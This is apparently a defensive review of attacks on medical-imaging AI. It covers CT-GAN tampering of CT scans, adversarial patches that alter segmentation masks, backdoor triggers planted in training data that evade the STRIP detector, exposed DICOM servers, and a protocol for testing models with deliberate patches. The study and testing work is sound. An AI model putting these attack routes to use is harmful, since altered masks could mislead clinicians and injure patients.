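- An insurer alters mildly abnormal eye images so that it pays for fewer operations.

Of the three examples, the drug trial is the most closely related to segmentation, because software can measure tumours from their segmentation masks. All three attackers handle the images as part of their normal business, so a firewall would not keep them out.

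*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) adds outsiders with other aims, who might give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis or alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. It also covers insurance fraud by patients, sabotage of research, terrorism and murder.

All of these cases are hypothetical, and neither paper documents anyone altering a real patient's image to mislead software. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs a radiology informatics society's security committee, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that no data have been published on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. This is only mildly reassuring, because a hospital that cannot check whether an image has changed might never discover an attack.

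Decoy servers give some idea of what intruders look for. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes one that received 3,425 DICOM requests in nine months. In *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) ran more realistic decoys for 424 days and recorded 67 medical-related attacks from 15 internet addresses. During an 86-day comparison with an older decoy, theirs logged four connection tests and five database searches. People are probing imaging servers, but searches suggest data theft more than tampering. Internet decoys also provide little evidence about insiders.

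### Changing the file in transit or storage

To alter a scan after it leaves the scanner, an attacker needs either write access to a machine that handles it, such as the PACS or an AI server, or control of a connection between two of these machines. The attacker could get that access through a stolen password, an internet-facing server, an insider or a visit to the building.

An attacker could then alter the scan with CT-GAN, which has two generative networks. One is trained to fill a small cube of a lung CT with a tumour, and the other to fill it with healthy-looking tissue. Mirsky and colleagues added tumours to 30 scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unaltered, then gave all 80 to three radiologists without mentioning tampering. They also tested a detection model that had won a major lung-cancer competition. The table gives the results by patient.

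| Reader | Added tumours: read as cancer | Removed tumours: read as free of cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Detection model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

These counts come from the paper's results table, but its text gives higher success rates. In the text, the attack succeeded against the model every time, although the table shows that the model still detected cancer in four scans after it had been removed. For the radiologists, the text gives removal rates of 94% and 95.8%, while the counts by patient give 90%. With either set of figures, both people and software usually accepted the altered scans.

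In a second trial, with 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack, but it still succeeded on most of the altered scans. The paper's introduction gives success rates of 60% for added tumours and 87% for removed ones, while its results section gives 70% and 90%.

Mirsky and colleagues also ran a covert test in a working hospital, with its permission. They attached a device to the connection between a CT scanner and the PACS, scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The test showed that brief physical access was enough to capture scans. One copy travelled without encryption. A second used TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted transfer, but its contents were still readable. A hospital therefore needs to inspect its actual traffic as well as its settings. The PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic.

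### What has changed since the hospital test

Hospitals have better guidance than they had in 2019, but many imaging servers are still open to the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers with a quick search. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, found 3,627 in late 2025. Both work for Trend Micro, which sells security products for such systems, but an academic survey a few weeks later found a similar number.

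That survey, *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026), filtered out decoys and other misleading responses, which reduced the apparent total by 39%. All 3,979 remaining services lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. When the team warned the people responsible, only a modest number fixed the problem. Because the search methods differed, these figures can't be used to measure how fast exposure has grown since 2019.

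The surveys also cannot show how many hospitals still leave their internal traffic unencrypted, which was the weakness in the hospital test. Only five of the servers Huq and Alves found used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, but a well-protected hospital would not appear in their search. Yaben and colleagues tested only whether each service accepted a connection and answered a basic message. They deliberately did not try to read or replace any scans, so the number of services on which an outsider could do so is unknown.

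Hospitals also have a larger network to protect than before. Cloud platforms hosted 31% of the servers that Huq and Alves found, and hospitals that send scans to a cloud service for AI analysis have another connection and another stored copy to secure. Intruders get into healthcare networks, and US healthcare organisations experienced 460 ransomware attacks in 2025, according to FBI figures in the Healthcare in Europe article.

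### An object in the scanner's field of view

An attacker who puts a physical pattern in front of the scanner needs no access to the network. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor sticking a patch on the lens of a retinal camera so that another company's software classifies every image as diseased.

They did not build this patch, but they tested digital ones on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. Patches made with full access to the model reduced accuracy from 88–95% to below 1%, and patches made on a separately trained model of the same design reduced it to below 10%. When they instead pasted in pieces of real images that the model strongly associated with the wrong diagnosis, accuracy stayed at 68–92%, so most of the drop came from the trained pattern. The experiment is not evidence that a patch can change distant parts of a segmentation mask, because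 these models give one label to the whole image and the patches were not kept away from the diseased area.

A physical patch would be harder to make for CT than for a camera. CT builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at many angles, so the attacker would need a solid object whose densities formed the right pattern after reconstruction. The object would also appear in the scan. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Mirsky and colleagues tested a physical patch.

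Staff can reduce this risk by controlling access to the scanner room and checking the equipment and the area around the patient before each scan. Developers can also make the software blank out everything outside the body before segmentation, provided this doesn't remove part of an organ. Encryption doesn't help, because the pattern is part of the genuine image.

### A compromised scanner or reconstruction step

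An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation or reconstruction software can alter the image before any other system receives it. The attacker could gain that control through malware, a false software update or a service engineer's account. Mirsky and colleagues point to a 2018 US government warning about Philips CT scanners, which had weak authentication and built-in passwords, and note that hospitals rarely update scanner software. The warning describes how someone could gain access to the scanner but does not report that anyone had altered scans.

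In a laboratory MRI experiment, Buğday and colleagues showed that small changes to raw measurements can put false detail into a reconstructed image. An attacker able to change those measurements could presumably also insert a remote patch, with exact pixel values, into the finished image.

To close this route, the vendor needs to supply authenticated updates, and the hospital needs to install them, restrict service accounts and allow only approved programs to run on the workstation. Regular scans of a test object could reveal an alteration that affects every image, but would miss one that activates only for a particular patient.

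### A trigger planted in training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model by adding altered examples to its training data. The model learns to mislabel a certain kind of object whenever a chosen pattern, called a trigger, is present, but works normally on other images. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, some way to put the trigger into a scan. They might reach the training data without entering the vendor's network, for example by supplying scans to a public collection.

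In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested such triggers on six segmentation networks and three collections of street and everyday photographs. They used ordinary objects, such as a motorcycle, as triggers and altered 10% of the training images. In one collection, they aimed to make the networks label cyclists and other riders as road. Across all the networks and collections, between 94% and almost 100% of the targeted pixels received the chosen label. The attack worked better when the false training labels also imitated the usual surroundings of the chosen class, which is further evidence that an attack can work through context.

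This is a kind of remote attack, because the trigger sat on a different part of the picture from the object it affected. It also needed much less space than the patches in *IPatch*. Abbasi and colleagues report consistently high success with triggers as small as 5 by 5 pixels in a 256 by 256 picture, or 0.04% of its area. Their distance test moved the trigger between 155 and 293 pixels from its position in training, and success stayed at 94% or above, though at least one of those results came from only two images. They did not measure how success changes with the trigger's distance from the target.

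Existing defences did poorly. Further training with a 20% share of clean data left the attack's success rate above 80%, and the STRIP detector missed at least 98% of the images with a trigger.

Abbasi and colleagues did not test medical images, and altering 10% of a medical collection might attract attention. In the set of 888 lung scans that Mirsky and colleagues used, 10% would be about 89 scans with deliberately wrong masks. An expert reviewing a sample of the masks would have a good chance of finding an altered one. Developers should also record where each scan and mask came from, restrict who can change them and store a digital fingerprint of each approved file. They need similar checks for any pretrained model they build on. A hospital cannot do most of this itself, so it has to ask the vendor for evidence.

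### Why not edit the tumour itself?

A remote patch is a poor choice for most attackers who can reach the files. It leaves the tumour visible, so it works only if people rely on the mask without checking it carefully against the scan. Someone who can edit a scan could instead remove the tumour from the image, as CT-GAN does, and mislead the radiologist as well as the software. An attacker with write access to the PACS could also leave the scan alone and edit the stored mask.

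Crude editing is not enough to fool a radiologist, however. Mirsky and colleagues automatically pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans and mixed them with ten genuine cancer scans. A radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of the genuine scans fake. An attacker therefore needs a convincing generative tool, but such tools have existed since 2019.

A remote patch might still be useful to an attacker who needs the tumour to look untouched, but it has an advantage over noise only if someone examines the tumour's own pixels for tampering and pays less attention to the rest of the scan. In Finlayson and colleagues' drug-trial example, outsiders may inspect the images after publication. They would find real tissue at the tumour, with no sign of editing there, even though the software's measurement was wrong. Faint noise over the tumour would also leave it visible, and whole-image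 noise has controlled medical masks much more precisely than any remote patch has.

Another possible advantage is that an attacker can make a universal patch once and reuse it on many scans, whereas CT-GAN has to choose a location and generate new tissue for each patient. This matters little to someone who can run software on the hospital's network, since CT-GAN is automatic and takes milliseconds, but it matters more to someone who cannot process each scan. However, universal patches are unreliable, since those in *IPatch* worked well for some classes and hardly at all for others.

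The objection is weakest when the attacker has no access to the file. Someone who can only place an object near the patient cannot edit the tumour in the image, and neither can someone who has planted a trigger in the training data and still has to get it into the scan. A remote attack makes most sense in these cases, but they also have the least medical evidence. An assessor should therefore ask about training data and physical access, even if the hospital's network is well protected.

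### Encryption and access control

TLS encrypts data between two machines and can let each confirm the other's identity. DICOM has had a TLS option since 2000. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) explains that a hospital can add it to older equipment through a gateway, a device that receives ordinary DICOM traffic and forwards it encrypted. Properly configured TLS would have prevented the team in the hospital test from reading or altering scans on the connection it covered. It does not protect files on the machines at either end.

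Access control determines who can change those files. DICOM systems identify themselves by a name, the AE title, but Yaben and colleagues point out that this name is sent in plain text and is easy to copy. User authentication is optional in the standard, and many products come with it switched off. Hospitals should switch it on, give each account only the permissions it needs and keep a log of changes. An AI server, for instance, needs to read scans and add masks, but not to overwrite the originals.

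The main recent guidance for radiology departments is Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a white paper from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It replaces guidance from 2019, and four of its authors presented the recommendations at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the recommendations include:

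- encryption, backups, firewalls and virtual private networks
- regular updates, with unused ports disabled and only approved applications allowed to run
- physical barriers around equipment
- response teams and regular simulations of attacks

Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine* adds that staff training is central, because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour. These measures mainly target ransomware and data theft, but they also make scans harder to reach. AuntMinnie's list does not include digital signatures, which a hospital would need to detect a change that got past the other controls.

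### Where a digital signature has to be applied

To sign an image, a device calculates a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) and encrypts it with a private key. The receiver decrypts the hash with the matching public key and compares it with one calculated from the image it received. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the DICOM standard, defines a creator signature that covers the pixel data, so a change anywhere in the image, even in a dark corner away from the tumour, invalidates the signature.

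The scanner should sign each image as soon as it creates it. If the PACS signs on arrival instead, an image altered on the way will carry a valid signature. The AI server has to verify the signature before segmenting the image, and the workstation before displaying it. The AI server should also sign its masks, for which it can use the creator signature, so that nobody can edit them unnoticed.

The standard does not require devices to sign images, and Eichelberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that very few scanners could. As a workaround, they describe a small computer beside the scanner that signs each image before forwarding it, though this leaves the short connection between the two unprotected.

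An attacker can also delete the signature. If a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, nobody may notice. Benoît Desjardins, who co-wrote the white paper, recommends in Diagnostic Imaging that receiving systems warn users when a signature is missing or unverifiable. It would be safer for AI software to refuse such a scan until someone has investigated.

The attacker might instead sign the altered image with another key. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) leaves each site to decide how it issues and checks the certificates that link keys to devices. A hospital should accept scanner signatures only from its own scanners and from outside sources it has approved. It should also exclude MD5, an old hashing method that the standard still permits, with a note that its inventors advise against using it.

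NEMA also defines an authorisation signature, which a technician or physician can add when approving an image. It lets later users confirm that the pixels are the ones the approver saw. If the approver overlooked a patch, the signature will still be valid.

Watermarking hides a signal in the pixels, so it is harder to remove than a signature. Eichelberg and colleagues explain that most proposals limit it to the background because it degrades the image. A remote patch would probably be in the background too, so a watermark designed to break when the pixels are altered might reveal the patch. But watermarking has no common standard, and the hidden signal could itself influence a neural network.

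A signature only shows that an image has not changed since signing. If the clinic or company controls the signing device, the signature therefore offers little protection against the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe. They suggest having a third party process the raw images, which would prevent anyone who stands to gain from doing that step. The table shows which routes remain open when the scanner's signature is valid.

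| Route | Does checking the scanner's signature reveal the attack? | Control still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan altered after signing | Yes, if the receiver checks every image and rejects unsigned ones | Protection of the signing keys |
| Object in the field of view | No, because the object is part of the original image | Supervision of the scanner room and checks before each scan |
| Scanner or reconstruction software compromised | No, if the alteration comes before signing | Authenticated updates and restricted service access |
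| Trigger planted in training data | Only if someone adds the trigger to the scan after signing | Checks on training scans, masks and pretrained models |
| Stored mask edited | No, because the scan itself is unchanged | A separate signature on the mask |

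## Tracing a wrong mask to patient harm

An altered scan that gets past a hospital's controls harms a patient only if the wrong mask changes a decision and nobody corrects it first. An assessor can trace this for any product with four questions:

- Which decision uses the mask?
- In which direction does an error do harm?
- How large must the error be to change the decision?
- Who would see the mask first?

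The table gives typical answers. The cut-offs are common conventions, and each hospital has its own protocols.

| Use | Decision | Harmful error | Size that matters | Who sees it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiotherapy, tumour | Where to aim the dose | Mask too small, or a lesion missing | A large part of the safety margin, which is often 3 to 15 mm | Radiation oncologist |
| Radiotherapy, healthy organ | Where to limit the dose | Part of the organ missing near the tumour | Enough to push the real organ over its dose limit | Dosimetrist, who designs the plan |
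| Tumour response | Whether to continue a drug | Mask too small on a growing tumour, or a new lesion missing | 20% growth in diameter, or any new lesion | Radiologist |
| Liver surgery | Whether enough liver will remain | Remaining liver overstated | A few per cent of the liver's volume, in a borderline case | Radiologist or surgeon |
| Ablation (destroying a tumour with heat or cold) | How large an area to destroy | Tumour mask too small | A few millimetres, since plans often aim for a 5 mm margin | Interventional radiologist |
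| Stroke | Whether to remove a clot | Dead tissue overstated | A few millilitres, near a cut-off | Stroke doctor |

### Two wrong masks and their Dice scores

Suppose that a patient has a spherical tumour 30 mm across and the mask loses a 3 mm rim all the way round:

- true volume: π/6 × 30³ mm³ = 14.1 mL
- volume of the mask: π/6 × 24³ mm³ = 7.2 mL
- Dice = 2 × 7.2 / (14.1 + 7.2) = 0.68

The mask misses almost half of the tumour, and any tester would notice the low score. In radiotherapy, though, the harm might be modest, because staff add a margin around the outlined tumour to allow for movement and for spread too fine to see. With a 5 mm margin, they would treat a region 34 mm across, which still covers the whole tumour but extends 2 mm beyond it instead of 5 mm.

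Now suppose that another patient has 100 mL of tumour in several places, and the mask omits a 0.5 mL metastasis, about 10 mm across:

- Dice = 2 × 99.5 / (100 + 99.5) = 0.997

This score is nearly perfect, but missing the metastasis could harm the patient more than losing the rim. A radiotherapy plan would not target the metastasis, and a surgeon might leave it behind. If the metastasis was new since the last scan, the doctor could also miss a sign that the drug had stopped working.

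A tester using only Dice scores would therefore rank these two masks the wrong way round. The score also depends on tumour size. If a tumour 60 mm across loses the same 3 mm rim, the score is 0.84. Counting missed lesions and measuring how far the edge has moved would reveal both kinds of error.

### Drug response, liver surgery and stroke

Doctors usually judge whether a cancer drug is working by RECIST, a set of criteria based on the sum of the longest diameters of selected tumours. The disease has progressed if this sum grows by at least 20% and at least 5 mm from its lowest value, or if a clear new tumour appears. A fall of at least 30% from the start of treatment counts as a partial response.

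The lost rim reduces the diameter from 30 to 24 mm, or 20%, so a stable tumour would not be mistaken for one that is responding to treatment. But the error could hide growth. Suppose the tumour has grown from 30 to 37 mm, an increase of 23%. A mask that loses 3 mm all round would give 31 mm, an increase of only 3%, and the patient might stay on a drug that has failed. A radiologist would find the error if they measured the tumour by hand instead of accepting the software's figure.

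In liver surgery, the dangerous error is to overstate how much liver will remain. Suppose the surgical team wants at least 25% to remain, and the true figure is 330 mL out of 1,500 mL, or 22%. If the mask adds 60 mL of a neighbouring organ to the part that will remain, the figure becomes 390 mL out of 1,560 mL, which is exactly 25%. This kind of error, in which a mask extends into an adjacent region, was also the easiest to produce in attacks on street scenes and chest X-rays.

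Stroke leaves doctors the least time to check a mask. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, they may use software to estimate the volume of tissue that has already died, known as the core. Some trials of clot removal excluded patients with a core of 70 mL or more. Under that rule, a patient with a 60 mL core could miss out on treatment if the mask showed 72 mL. Later trials found that many patients with larger cores benefit too, so a doctor is now less likely to refuse treatment because of this number alone. Much of the software finds the core with fixed blood-flow thresholds instead of a neural network, so a remote patch of the kind studied here would not affect that step.

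These examples are calculations. Radiotherapy provides more direct evidence, because researchers can give planning software a wrong contour and recalculate the dose.

### How contour errors change the dose

The size of the effect depends greatly on where the error is. Mody, Huiskes and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*, tested ordinary errors in 100 patients. They created new treatment plans from a commercial product's unedited contours of healthy organs, then compared the organ doses with those from plans based on manual contours. The median difference was 2.0% for X-ray treatment and 2.6% for proton treatment. Recreating the original plans with the same manual contours changed doses by 1.0% and 1.5%, so the automatic contours probably caused only part of the difference. The median change in the modelled risk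 of complications was no more than 0.3 percentage points.

This is good evidence that most automatic organ contours are safe enough to be useful. But Mody and colleagues also found that the Dice score was a poor guide to the dose, and almost uncorrelated with it for the brainstem and spinal cord. A small error beside the tumour could matter much more than a large one far from the beam, which may have no effect.

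Small errors in margins matter. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, created prostate plans in which the margin was 3 mm all round, instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. The PTV, or planning target volume, is the treated region including its margin. They measured the dose that reached at least 98% of the region that should have been treated. The median fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (Gy), below the 57 Gy the plan required. For the pelvic lymph nodes, it fell from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy. Most of the loss would have been in the margin, so these figures do not show that the tumour itself received too little.

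*Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, by Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022), provides the closest evidence of how a false lesion added by a remote patch could affect radiation dose. They added small false islands to the treatment target of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and recalculated the plan in 61 simulated scenarios. The real tumour still received nearly its full dose. The harm came from extra dose to healthy brain, mainly between the tumour and the island, where the dose could rise by a few dozen gray. Organs in that path also received more. In general, larger and more distant islands could have a greater effect, but the planning software ignored islands smaller than about 10 cubic millimetres.

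Poel and colleagues then trained nnU-Net models on 80 patients and tested them on 20 others. Even without an attacker, 56 of the 120 treatment targets built from the models' masks contained at least one false island. The islands were on average 38.5 mm from the main target and about 1 mL in volume. The team calculated the dose for five of these cases, and in all five, removing the island brought the plan closer to the reference plan.

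That result makes the finding in *IPatch* that isolated false objects were hard to create slightly less reassuring. If a brain-tumour model already produces such objects without an attack, it may be easier to make it produce one where an attacker wants it, though nobody has tested this. Automatically deleting every isolated object isn't a safe remedy, because real brain tumours can also have separate parts.

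Missing tumour is harder to study, since experts often disagree about where a tumour ends. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2017) reviews a study in which five doctors outlined the lung tumours of eight patients. When the researchers applied a plan made for one doctor's outline to another doctor's, the modelled chance of controlling the tumour fell from 51% to 42%. In another study reviewed there, seven doctors outlined a salivary gland in 10 patients, and 46% of the outlines differed enough from the clinical outline to have led to a different treatment plan.

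### Documented harm to patients

The evidence that poor radiotherapy harms patients is strong, but much less of it concerns contours. Chang and colleagues found no study that directly measured how contour differences affect patients' outcomes. They cite a large trial in head and neck cancer in which two-year survival was 50% among patients whose plans failed the trial's quality review and 70% among those whose plans followed the protocol. But only 24 of the 97 failed plans had incorrect contours. Serious faults were also much more common at centres that treated few trial patients, and care at those centres may have differed in other ways.

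*Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* cites a meta-analysis with a similar result, in which departures from the treatment protocol were associated with a 74% higher risk of death. That figure also covers every kind of departure.

A later trial links contours to outcomes in individual patients. Of its 182 patients, nine had throat cancer that returned in or near the treated area. Corry, Moore and colleagues (2024) examined all nine treatment plans in *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the TROG 12.01 randomised trial* and found that four had major faults that probably contributed. In three, the doctor had drawn the tumour or the affected lymph nodes too small, and in the fourth the margin was too narrow. Two of these four patients died of their disease. By comparison, among the 65 treated patients who had a full review as part of the trial, about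 14% had plans with major faults.

The sample was only nine patients, and the reviewer knew that the cancer had returned in all of them, which may have made faults easier to find. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a contour a few millimetres too small can contribute to a recurrence. One of the faulty contours had already passed an earlier review.

Incident reports show errors that staff caught in time. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO, 2024) describes a physicist who spotted a mistake that could have sent a single large dose to the wrong part of a patient's spine. In ASTRO's *Case Study 09*, an oncologist meant to extend a tumour contour by 20 mm but extended it by only 7 mm, then approved the plan. The second physics check caught the error because the contour's name included the intended distance.

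All of these were human mistakes, and none involved an attack, but approval of faulty plans is a recognised problem. *Use of automation to eliminate shift errors* cites an analysis of 396 high-priority US incident reports, 44% of which involved either an approved but faulty plan or an error in positioning the patient.

### How well doctors correct automatic contours

Manufacturers and regulators rely on a clinician to review masks before use. The best recent test of that safeguard is *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026). In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff adjust the plan to the patient's anatomy at each session. Software transferred the contour of a bladder cancer target from one scan to a later one, and 13 physicians corrected the result with both scans side by side. The team selected 13 parts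 of the contour where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each physician corrected the two versions on different days, without knowing which algorithm had produced each.

Physician review left much of the software's error in place, so the starting contour still mattered. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the contour that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, 70% of the original error remained. The best physician left 43% of it, and at least one removed essentially none. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience did somewhat better than those with less.

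The remaining errors were large enough to affect treatment. The team combined all the physicians' corrected contours and calculated the dose to the parts of the target that the combined contour still missed. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of these parts received an effective dose below 95% of the prescription, and with a 7 mm margin, 8% did. They were small, typically 1.4% of the target. A single physician's contour could be worse than the combined one.

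If a reviewer left 70% of the error in the mask of the 30 mm tumour described earlier, the missing rim would shrink from 3 mm to 2.1 mm, and the mask would cover 9.0 mL instead of the tumour's full 14.1 mL. This is only an illustration, because the edge of a bladder target includes tissue that looks normal, and a doctor would find it easier to correct the mask of a tumour with a sharp edge.

A second opinion may also be less independent than it seems, because agreement between two people who started from the same mask is weak evidence that the mask is right. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) had two oncologists outline the prostate in 15 patients, first from scratch and later by editing AI contours. The Dice score between their contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89 when they edited. Yet for the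 prostate and rectum, the edited contours were generally no closer to an expert panel's reference than those drawn from scratch. The differences between contours had little effect on the dose once the team made a new plan for each one.

### Reviews with planted errors

Experiments with planted errors have had mixed results on whether staff notice mistakes. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), physicists reviewed contours without knowing that some contained errors. In one case the team had deleted ten slices of a cervical cancer target, which left gaps that anyone scrolling through the scan could see. The system also warned of large edits.

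The first physicist found half of the planted errors before a display fault stopped the test. The team restarted it with fewer plans and with missing slices as the only error, and every physicist missed them. The abstract's detection rate of zero leaves out the first result. The physicists were not used to being responsible for contours, and they found the report too long. The team concluded that this step could not serve as a check on contours and that an oncologist would have to review them thoroughly. Four physicists are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the test shows that trained staff can miss a large, visible gap.

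Court and colleagues ran a similar test with the shortened margins. Two of five physicists never commented on margins and missed every error. The other three caught every error but also wrongly flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the plans with correct margins. A reviewer who raises that many false alarms offers little protection, since colleagues would soon stop acting on the alarms. Noting the margin in the contour's name didn't help, although a name had exposed the error in the ASTRO case.

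A checklist seems to help people catch errors in plans. In a test with five errors in every ten plans, eight physicists caught 68% of errors without a checklist and 88% with one (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022, *Development and validation of a checklist*). Their detection rate for a target that the plan did not cover correctly rose from 50% to 100%. They used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Trainees randomly assigned to use a checklist caught 70% of errors, compared with 53% for those without one, but this difference could be due to chance. Only one of the six trainees with the checklist noticed the wrongly covered target.

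The checklist paper cites earlier research in which physicists' review alone caught 63% of errors, while all the usual checks together caught 97%. This is less reassuring for a wrong mask than for mistakes that show up in several places, because the later checks may all use the same mask. If a metastasis is missing from the target, the plan can still meet every dose requirement for the target as drawn.

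### Organising review so that it works

Only 19% of respondents to a survey in *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation* had a formal process for physicians to review the contours of healthy organs, which dosimetrists or physicists usually draw. In *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the Royal College of Radiologists asks UK hospitals to give staff dedicated time to review and edit automatic contours, to test each auto-contouring system on local patients before use, and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

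The experiments also suggest that a reviewer could look at the scan with the mask hidden, note the number and approximate size of the lesions, and only then display the mask, to have an independent judgement to compare it with. Guberina and colleagues did not test this method, and it would take extra time, so a hospital might reserve it for masks that could change a major decision. A later section covers automatic checks that can support the reviewer.

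Sometimes an automatic contour exposes a human error. ASTRO (2022) describes a lung cancer case in which the doctor's target extended into an area that had already received radiation. An automatic contour matched the active area on the PET scan much better, which helped prompt a physicist to question the doctor's target. Over-reliance is a reason to organise review carefully, but it does not by itself justify giving up automatic contours.

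### Spotting fake images is a different task

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used a generative network to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists then judged a mixture of real and altered images, and identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Studies of altered and synthetic images like this one are often cited in discussions of attacks, but they don't measure the harm a wrong segmentation mask does to patients.

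The radiologists next studied 100 examples that each showed a real image beside its altered version. In a new test, two radiologists clearly improved and the least experienced one got worse. Results across all five ranged from 27% to 70%. Some radiologists also became more likely to call real images fake.

*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, *Radiology*, March 2026), the latest study, tested whether 17 radiologists from six countries could recognise entirely synthetic X-rays. Half of the 264 images they saw came from ChatGPT or RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays. According to SciTechDaily, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were AI-generated before being told. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, regardless of their years of experience. In The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool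 radiologists*, Tordjman warns that hackers could insert such images into hospital systems.

None of these figures measures how often a clinician would notice the effect of a remote patch. In both studies, the radiologists had to decide whether an image was authentic, with no separate output to compare it with. When a remote patch hides a tumour from the software, the tumour is still in the scan, so a reviewer can catch the error by seeing that the tumour has no mask, even without recognising the tampering.

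Zhou and colleagues argue that experts could readily catch an attack that leaves the image looking unchanged, because the software's output would contradict what they see. They did not test this, and the contour experiments give reason to doubt it. In Guberina and colleagues' study, physicians could see the anatomy and still left most of the error uncorrected. The physicists in the 2023 hazard test could also have seen the missing slices.

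How easily a reviewer notices the error probably depends on its form. A large tumour with no mask should stand out to a doctor who already knows about it. A boundary that has moved by 3 mm is harder to notice, because experts' own contours often differ by more than that. Leaving a small metastasis out of the mask may be the most dangerous error, since it can change the treatment but leaves no misplaced line for the reviewer to see.

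### From ordinary errors to an attack

No documented case shows a remote patch harming a patient, so any estimate of the harm has to start from ordinary errors. Planning software calculates the dose from the mask regardless of what made the mask wrong, so a patch that removed a metastasis from the mask would have the same effect on the plan as an accidental omission. It is much less certain that a patch could produce such a mask in a medical product, or that staff would accept it.

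An attack could do more harm than studies of average errors suggest. Mody and colleagues measured small dose changes from errors that occurred wherever the software happened to fail, but an attacker could choose an organ right beside the tumour. Guberina and colleagues point out that random errors partly cancel out when staff redraw the target at each session. In conventional treatment, however, one planning scan can determine the dose for the whole course, so a single successful attack on that scan could affect every session. The course was 35 sessions in the trial that Corry and colleagues studied.

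An attack might be easier to notice than an ordinary error. The patches in *IPatch* also disturbed nearby labels, and a ragged mask in an odd place would probably attract attention. In radiotherapy, several people can see the mask before treatment begins. But if tumour-measuring software sends only a volume to the radiology report, the doctor who reads it can't compare the mask with the scan, and perhaps nobody else will.

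## Testing a model with deliberate patches

Staff cannot be relied on to catch every wrong mask, so a manufacturer or independent evaluator should test whether a patch can cause one before a product is used. Stored, de-identified scans are enough for these tests. Nobody appears to have published a protocol for remote patches on medical scans, so the evaluator has to adapt methods from street scenes and from whole-image attacks. The evaluator should use copies of the scans on a computer with no connection to the PACS, because an altered scan could cause harm if it reached a patient's record.

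### Defining a clinical failure

The evaluator should write down what counts as a failure before running any attack. For software that measures liver tumours, a scan might fail if a patch elsewhere makes the software do any of the following:

- leave out a tumour at least 10 mm across that it found on the unaltered scan
- understate a tumour's longest diameter by at least 20% and at least 5 mm
- add a false tumour of 0.5 mL or more

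Radiotherapy software would need other limits, such as an edge that moves by more than half the safety margin.

The evaluator should compare the mask from the patched scan with the mask from the unaltered scan, to check whether the patch caused the change, and with an expert's outline, to check whether the change is an error. Without the expert's outline, a patch that happened to correct a mistake would count as a failure. The evaluator should separately report tumours that the software missed on the unaltered scan, since a patch can't hide a tumour that was already missed.

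### Choosing the patch and its position

Patch widths of 25, 50 and 95 mm would cover a useful range on CT. The largest is the size of the patches that nearly always worked in *IPatch*, scaled to a CT slice, while smaller patches are easier to hide.

The range of intensities allowed in the patch matters as much as its size. Limiting the patch to values that look black on the radiologist's screen simulates an attacker who wants to avoid notice. Limiting it to values found in ordinary tissue, bone and metal simulates one who places an object near the patient. Allowing every value the file can store simulates one who edits the file and does not care how it looks. Allowing every value gives the most cautious result, but a product that fails only under that condition has a different problem from one that fails with a patch nobody can see.

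The evaluator should place patches in the dark margin, in the first and last slices, and on an organ unrelated to the target. They should test distances of, say, 20, 50 and 100 mm, measured from the patch's edge to the nearest voxel of the target. They should also place one patch beyond the reach calculated from the software's design. If that patch changes the target's labels, the calculation omitted a route by which patches can affect them, such as normalisation or post-processing.

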